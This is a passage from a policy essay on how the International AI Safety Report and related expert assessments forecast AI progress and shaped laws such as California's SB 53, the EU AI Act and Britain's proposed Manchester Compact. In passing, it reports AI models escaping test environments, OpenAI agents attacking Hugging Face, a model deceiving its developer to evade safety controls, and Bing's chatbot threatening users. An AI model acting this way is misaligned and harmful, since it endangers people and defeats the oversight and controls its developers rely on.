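The choice of trend mattered more. The seven-month doubling time is an average over 2019 to 2025, and growth sped up during that period. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about METR's revised figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Starting from half an hour in November 2025, doubling every seven months gives 1.8 hours by the end of 2026, while the faster trend gives about six. Todd had predicted about six hours and in October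 still thought that was on track.

METR published its revision on 29 January, five days before the report came out and too late for Bengio's team to use. But forecasters had been arguing for months about whether the faster pace would last, and the report gave only the long-run average for task lengths, without a second projection at the faster rate. Todd says he often split the difference between the two trends, and so forecast progress that was too slow.

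A shorter review would not have fixed this. Publishing a report on the day of its cut-off would have gained a factor of 1.2, or 1.5 on the faster trend, but reading the same report a year later loses a factor of between 3 and 10. More frequent publications like the Key Updates would help more, because significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks", as Bengio and colleagues wrote in the first of them.

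### What can be blamed on consensus

There is one small sign that review made the text more cautious. In their October 2025 article, Bengio and the two lead writers suggested that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau. Four months later, in the reviewed report, the three and their colleagues wrote that there was "little expert consensus" on which path was most likely, and listed a plateau among the plausible ones. Capabilities did keep improving, as the article had suggested. The chair's note on o3, which he had added late and under his own name, was also right.

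These are only two cases, and both have other explanations. Bengio wrote the note after seeing o3's results, which the chapter writers had not seen. The 2026 edition also states that most experts expect AI to keep improving, so it differs from the article in emphasis. Its worst numerical error, on FrontierMath, came from a survey, not from negotiation over wording.

The most likely explanation for most of the error is that nearly everyone expected slower progress, and a synthesis of expert opinion will repeat the mistakes experts share. Lag added to the error. Consensus may also have contributed, as it probably did to the IPCC's low range for sea level, but the errors can be explained without it.

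### Why the evidence is thin

The 12 statements come from only two editions and two short updates, and they are not 12 independent tests. Seven concern the pace of progress, and three of those seven are checked against METR's task suite. The three clear misses (on hours-long tasks, FrontierMath and mathematical insight) all understate progress. If errors were equally likely in either direction, three independent misses would all point the same way a quarter of the time. Two of the three are about mathematics and so are not fully independent, which makes agreement by chance more likely still. Todd's wider set of forecasts is better evidence of a general tendency, though many of them also concern the same few benchmarks.

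Hindsight also affects which statements are selected. It is easy to see in December 2026 that FrontierMath deserved attention, but much harder to tell which dull, correct statement should have been listed with it. A fairer test would set the list of statements and the scoring rules on the day a report is published, as forecasting tournaments do.

Most importantly, nobody wrote a second assessment with the same scope, sources and cut-off date but without the expert panel and outside reviewers, so the report has no direct comparison. Todd and the METR researcher come closest, but they made numerical forecasts about a handful of measures, whereas Bengio's team had to cover everything from biological weapons to AI companions. Todd and the METR researcher didn't attempt those broader subjects, and they might have done no better on them than Bengio's team.

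## How the reports are used in policy

Governments have given some of these documents legal force, cited others as evidence, and let some influence what ministers discuss. They have also praised reports without acting on them, or quoted only the parts that suited them. Legal force is the easiest of these uses to trace because legislators have to write it into a law.

### Presumption of conformity

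The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are mostly general. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must make it appropriately accurate, but has to work out what that means. A harmonised standard supplies the detail, and a company that follows one gains a *presumption of conformity*. This takes five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on one of the Act's requirements, and their committee writes and adopts it.
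2. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and publishes its reference in the Official Journal. Until then, following it has no special legal effect.
3. A company designs its system to the standard and records how it did so.
4. The company assesses the system against the Act. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, it can do this itself. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.
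5. Regulators must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. If they disagree, they have to show why.

A company can use its own method instead, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. A company that follows EN 18286, the standard on quality management, gains no presumption that its software is accurate or that people can oversee it. For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, following standards can also save money. Makers who apply the harmonised standards in full may assess these systems themselves, while others need an independent body to do it.

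The Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Developers who signed it can use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but they get no presumption of conformity. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

### American laws that refer to NIST

American states have used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mainly to give companies a legal defence. Under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, a company that finds and fixes a violation can defend itself by proving that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. A 2025 Texas law offers a similar defence to companies that discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

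Both laws refer to the latest version of the NIST document, which keeps them up to date but also lets a federal agency change what counts as compliance without a vote in either state. If NIST deletes the references to diversity, equity and inclusion, as the Trump administration wants, a company in Colorado might defend itself with a document that contains less about discrimination, the main harm that Colorado's legislators wanted to prevent.

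California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most strictly to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They face fines of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish it or for making materially false statements about compliance. A developer apparently doesn't have to follow any particular standard, as long as it is honest about what it does.

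### From Bengio's report to a California law

SB 53 is also the best place to look for the influence of the International AI Safety Report. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked three academic leaders to prepare a report.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote that they "build directly upon" the first full edition of Bengio's report. They took from it their definition of artificial general intelligence, their account of what current models could do and their three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks). They also quoted its passage on the evidence dilemma at length and used it to argue for rules that would produce more evidence, such as public disclosure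 and incident reporting.

The California report draws substantially on Bengio's report, but the groups behind them were not independent. Rishi Bommasani and Deborah Raji helped write both reports, and Bengio reviewed the California draft, so the citation isn't evidence that Bengio's report had persuaded anyone new.

The next link, from the California report to SB 53, is weaker, because most of the law's main elements were already in the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, said the bill put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

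| Element | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | California report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety plans** | Yes | Favoured | Yes |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | Favoured | Yes |
| **Reports of serious incidents** | Yes | Favoured | Yes |
| **Threshold of 10²⁶ operations** | Yes, with a cost threshold | Favoured adaptable thresholds, without choosing a number | Yes, with a revenue threshold for the strictest duties |
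| **Checks by outsiders** | Yearly audits | Favoured | No |

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before even the interim edition of Bengio's report came out, so neither report can be the source of these ideas. The California report may still have helped by giving the governor, who had asked for evidence, a respectable reason to sign a narrower bill. But legislators left out the outside checks, the most obvious way to verify developers' claims.

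The checks returned later, after the political situation had changed. In November 2026, Newsom published proposals for mandatory independent testing, state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, and possible limits on AI that improves itself. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) connects the proposals with dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts who advised Newsom, had reviewed the 2025 draft, so the people involved may have carried the report's ideas forward, but the incidents are the simpler explanation for the timing.

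### What citation counts measure

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often governments cite the International AI Safety Report. The OECD keeps a list of institutions that cite its AI observatory. The list includes World Bank publications that use OECD data or recommend OECD principles. Such a list shows that a source has readers, but its compiler has no reason to look for governments that ignored the source.

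*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal consultations about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. This is awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy, although they may know things that they can't cite. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups.

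But Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to regulators, not how regulators used it. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

Citation counts can understate how much governments use research, since officials can use it without citing it. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines Overton, a large database of policy documents, and finds that government documents are less likely to cite academic research than those from other organisations. This may reflect how officials write, or how well Overton's software recognises their references, as much as how they make decisions.

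*The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) reports that 3 of 108 American publications on AI and policy cited a preprint in 2015, compared with 580 of 1,535 in 2024. These are academic publications, so the figures don't show that governments came to rely on preprints.

### How to test for influence

A citation is weak evidence that a report influenced a policy, because a minister who has already decided on the policy can ask an adviser to find a respectable source for it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a report influenced officials, and that they would cite it with 90% probability if it did and 60% if it didn't. A citation then multiplies the odds of influence by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to only 60%.

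Researchers should look for evidence that would be surprising if the report had made no difference. For example, officials might change a draft law soon after the report came out, in a way that matches an unusual finding in it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that this happens in 40% of cases where a report had influence and 4% of cases where it didn't. Seeing such a change would then raise the odds of influence tenfold, and the probability from 50% to about 91%.

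Political scientists call this kind of research *process tracing*. For an AI report, it would require dated drafts of the policy, internal briefings, and interviews with the people who wrote them. The researcher would have to establish what officials planned before they saw the report, and then test rival explanations such as lobbying, a recent incident or a similar law elsewhere. In California, the text of SB 1047 shows what legislators proposed before the report, but most governments don't publish a comparable record.

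### What the summits discussed

Bengio's team timed both full editions of the report to reach ministers about two weeks before a summit. The report's subjects did not dominate the meetings in Paris in February 2025 or New Delhi in February 2026, so it probably did not set the agenda. However, the Paris summit had more in common with the report than its critics suggest.

The tone had clearly changed since Bletchley. Bommasani contrasts US Vice President Kamala Harris, who in 2023 wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", with her successor JD Vance, who said in Paris, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." About 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, which concentrated on digital divides, market concentration, jobs and sustainability. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain complained that the text did too little on national security and offered too little practical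 clarity about global governance.

The 2025 edition covered all of those Paris topics, among what Bengio's team called systemic risks. The summit therefore took up part of the report, but it neglected the chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A year later the summit and the report overlapped less, because both had changed. India organised its summit around seven themes, only one of which was safe and trusted AI, and put much of its effort into access to computing power, skills and social inclusion. The 2026 edition was narrower and left out most of the material closest to India's concerns.

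More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The American government had declined to back Bengio's report weeks earlier, but the declaration was easier to accept because it was general and voluntary, and implied no view on how dangerous AI is.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, also shifted its focus from the risks of AI towards its benefits. According to Lawfare, the G7's 2023 code of conduct, which mentions self-replicating models, emphasised risk heavily, while its 2024 documents covered both risks and benefits. In 2025 the leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity. This shift happened while evidence for several risks was growing, so the reports were not steering the discussion. They may have kept safety from being dropped altogether, but it is impossible to know how the summits would have gone without them.

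Bengio's team depends on a host government to include its report in a summit, whereas the UN Panel's mandate guarantees that it can present at the Global Dialogue. But no delegation at the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 had to respond to the Panel's presentation.

### Endorsement without action, and selective use

Britain has the longest record of supporting these assessments without passing a general law on advanced AI. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Bengio's appointment at Bletchley, he said that Britain should fully understand AI before regulating it, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. More than a year later, it had not introduced a bill, a delay that LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters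 of this generation* (2025) criticized. By then Britain had published an interim report, a full edition and two Key Updates.

Commissioning a report let ministers show concern about AI while postponing decisions that companies would have opposed. The delay doesn't prove that the government used the report as a substitute for action. LabourList blamed competing priorities, which are common in a new government.

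A letter from the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, is a clearer example of selective use. On 24 February 2025, he explained to a parliamentary committee why he had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (Kyle, 2025). He cited Bengio's report for the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not just from people who misuse them. In the same letter, he said the institute would not focus on bias.

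The report Kyle cited covered both bias and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues, summarising the same edition, put bias among the risks with clear evidence of harm, and loss of control among those where the evidence was still growing. Kyle therefore used the report to support attention to the less certain risk and didn't mention what it said about bias. In his defence, he said that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and a specialised institute can't cover everything. He also admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risks from models. Bengio's report was not the reason for his choice, though the choice may have been sensible.

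The same findings can also support opposite positions. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief, the government said that AISI's findings would inform existing regulators, which implied that Britain didn't need a new one. A peer replied by quoting AISI's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Both relied on AISI, which had not said whether existing regulators were enough.

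### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom's veto and Sunak's caution both raise the question of how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence favours delay. It cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research for decades while their products did harm.

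More fundamentally, they argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and unprecedented ones leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect certain risks, even if every study it reads is sound.

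Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label provides information.

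By one count of 15 process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and arranging outside risk assessments, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part by February 2025. Britain had adopted one, its testing institute. It had done the most of any country to synthesise the evidence, but little to make developers produce more of it.

Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, present their work as a foundation for evidence-based policy. But they define evidence broadly enough to include simulations, historical comparisons and theory, and point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. They also want policy to generate evidence through disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Casper and colleagues largely agree with them on these measures.

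The remaining disagreement is about costly restrictions. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This prevents governments from blaming AI for old problems. However, Casper and colleagues warn that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so opponents of regulation can keep asking for better ones. They also criticise an earlier article by Bommasani and 16 others, which called for evidence-based policy, for not disclosing that five of his co-authors had ties to companies. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute the idea of marginal risk.

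The case for process rules is stronger than the case for waiting, at least for measures that cost companies little, such as registration. Companies object that such rules are a burden and a first step towards stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require, and that democracy is working as it should if the information gathered later persuades legislators to go further.

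A process rule produces evidence only about what its drafters thought to ask for. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so a similar attack might go unreported unless it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Newsom's proposal to widen incident reporting would help, but it came after the kind of event that the drafters should have anticipated.

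### For and against policy neutrality

Bengio and colleagues avoid this dispute by making no policy recommendations. The best argument for this approach is that evidence cannot settle a choice between values. Two ministers may agree on how much a model raises the risk of cyberattacks and still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to prevent them. Voters can remove ministers over that choice, but they cannot remove a panel of scientists. Making no recommendations also lets governments with very different policies share a report, and it keeps readers from rejecting the findings because they dislike a proposed remedy.

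One objection to neutrality is that it makes a report too easy to endorse. The Australian government can publicise the 2026 edition's evidence of real-world harm, and note that it makes no specific recommendations, without implying that Australian law should change. If a report listed necessary measures, a government that welcomed it would have to adopt them or explain why it hadn't. Neutrality can also hide a judgement, because writing at length about safeguards and briefly about costs influences readers' priorities.

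The California report was a compromise in that Bommasani and colleagues set out principles on disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblowers without arguing for or against any bill. Legislators and their critics could then see which parts of the advice the legislators had followed. Setting out such principles was easier in a report to one governor than it would be in one that 30 governments support.

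Another option is to keep recommendations out of the reports but have governments announce, before an edition appears, what they would do if it reported certain findings, such as that models could evade the standard safety tests. Scientists would judge whether the condition had been met, and politicians would remain responsible for the policy. A government could still break its promise, but people would notice.

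### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the date of the planned agreement as the Manchester summit of 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four parts:

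- People stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The compact openly draws on only one assessment, the letter from AISI's directors. 10 Downing Street named neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel in its announcement, though both cover the loss of human control. The Straits Times reports that Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to the committee, including its hedge. AISI's directors were "highly uncertain", but the Associated Press understated this, reporting that the institute "is not certain".

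The letter can't have prompted the whole plan. In September, two months before the letter, Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian news report, reported Burnham's promise to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global principles and standards. AISI had been briefing the government all along, so its earlier work may have influenced him, but the letter could only have affected the plan's urgency and details.

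Other things could also have affected them. A cyberattack that Burnham described as AI-enabled had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that month calling for risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. The third part of the compact closely resembles those proposals. It also resembles the measures Casper and colleagues listed in 2025 and those California's legislators debated in 2024. These ideas were so common by late 2026 that similar wording is almost no evidence of where Burnham's advisers found them.

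The International AI Safety Report may still have had an indirect influence, since AISI's staff organise it and know its contents well. Confirming this would require seeing the briefings that Burnham received before September. Without them, the public record supports only the conclusion that a government institute's own judgement had more visible influence than either of the consensus reports. AISI could answer the prime minister's question within days and tell him what it believed, whereas Bengio's team had last published a full edition in February and would not have told him what to do.

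The G20 has adopted expert texts from elsewhere before. Turobov (2025) recounts in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that its non-binding 2019 AI principles came from the OECD. Turobov examined 71 G20 documents and found no language of competition or rivalry in their passages on AI, although the United States and China were plainly competing at the time. Agreement on inspections is therefore likely to be harder than agreement on friendly wording. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

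AISI plans to publish its proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Negotiators will then have a public starting text, so anyone can compare it with what the leaders sign in Manchester to see which of the experts' proposals were kept.
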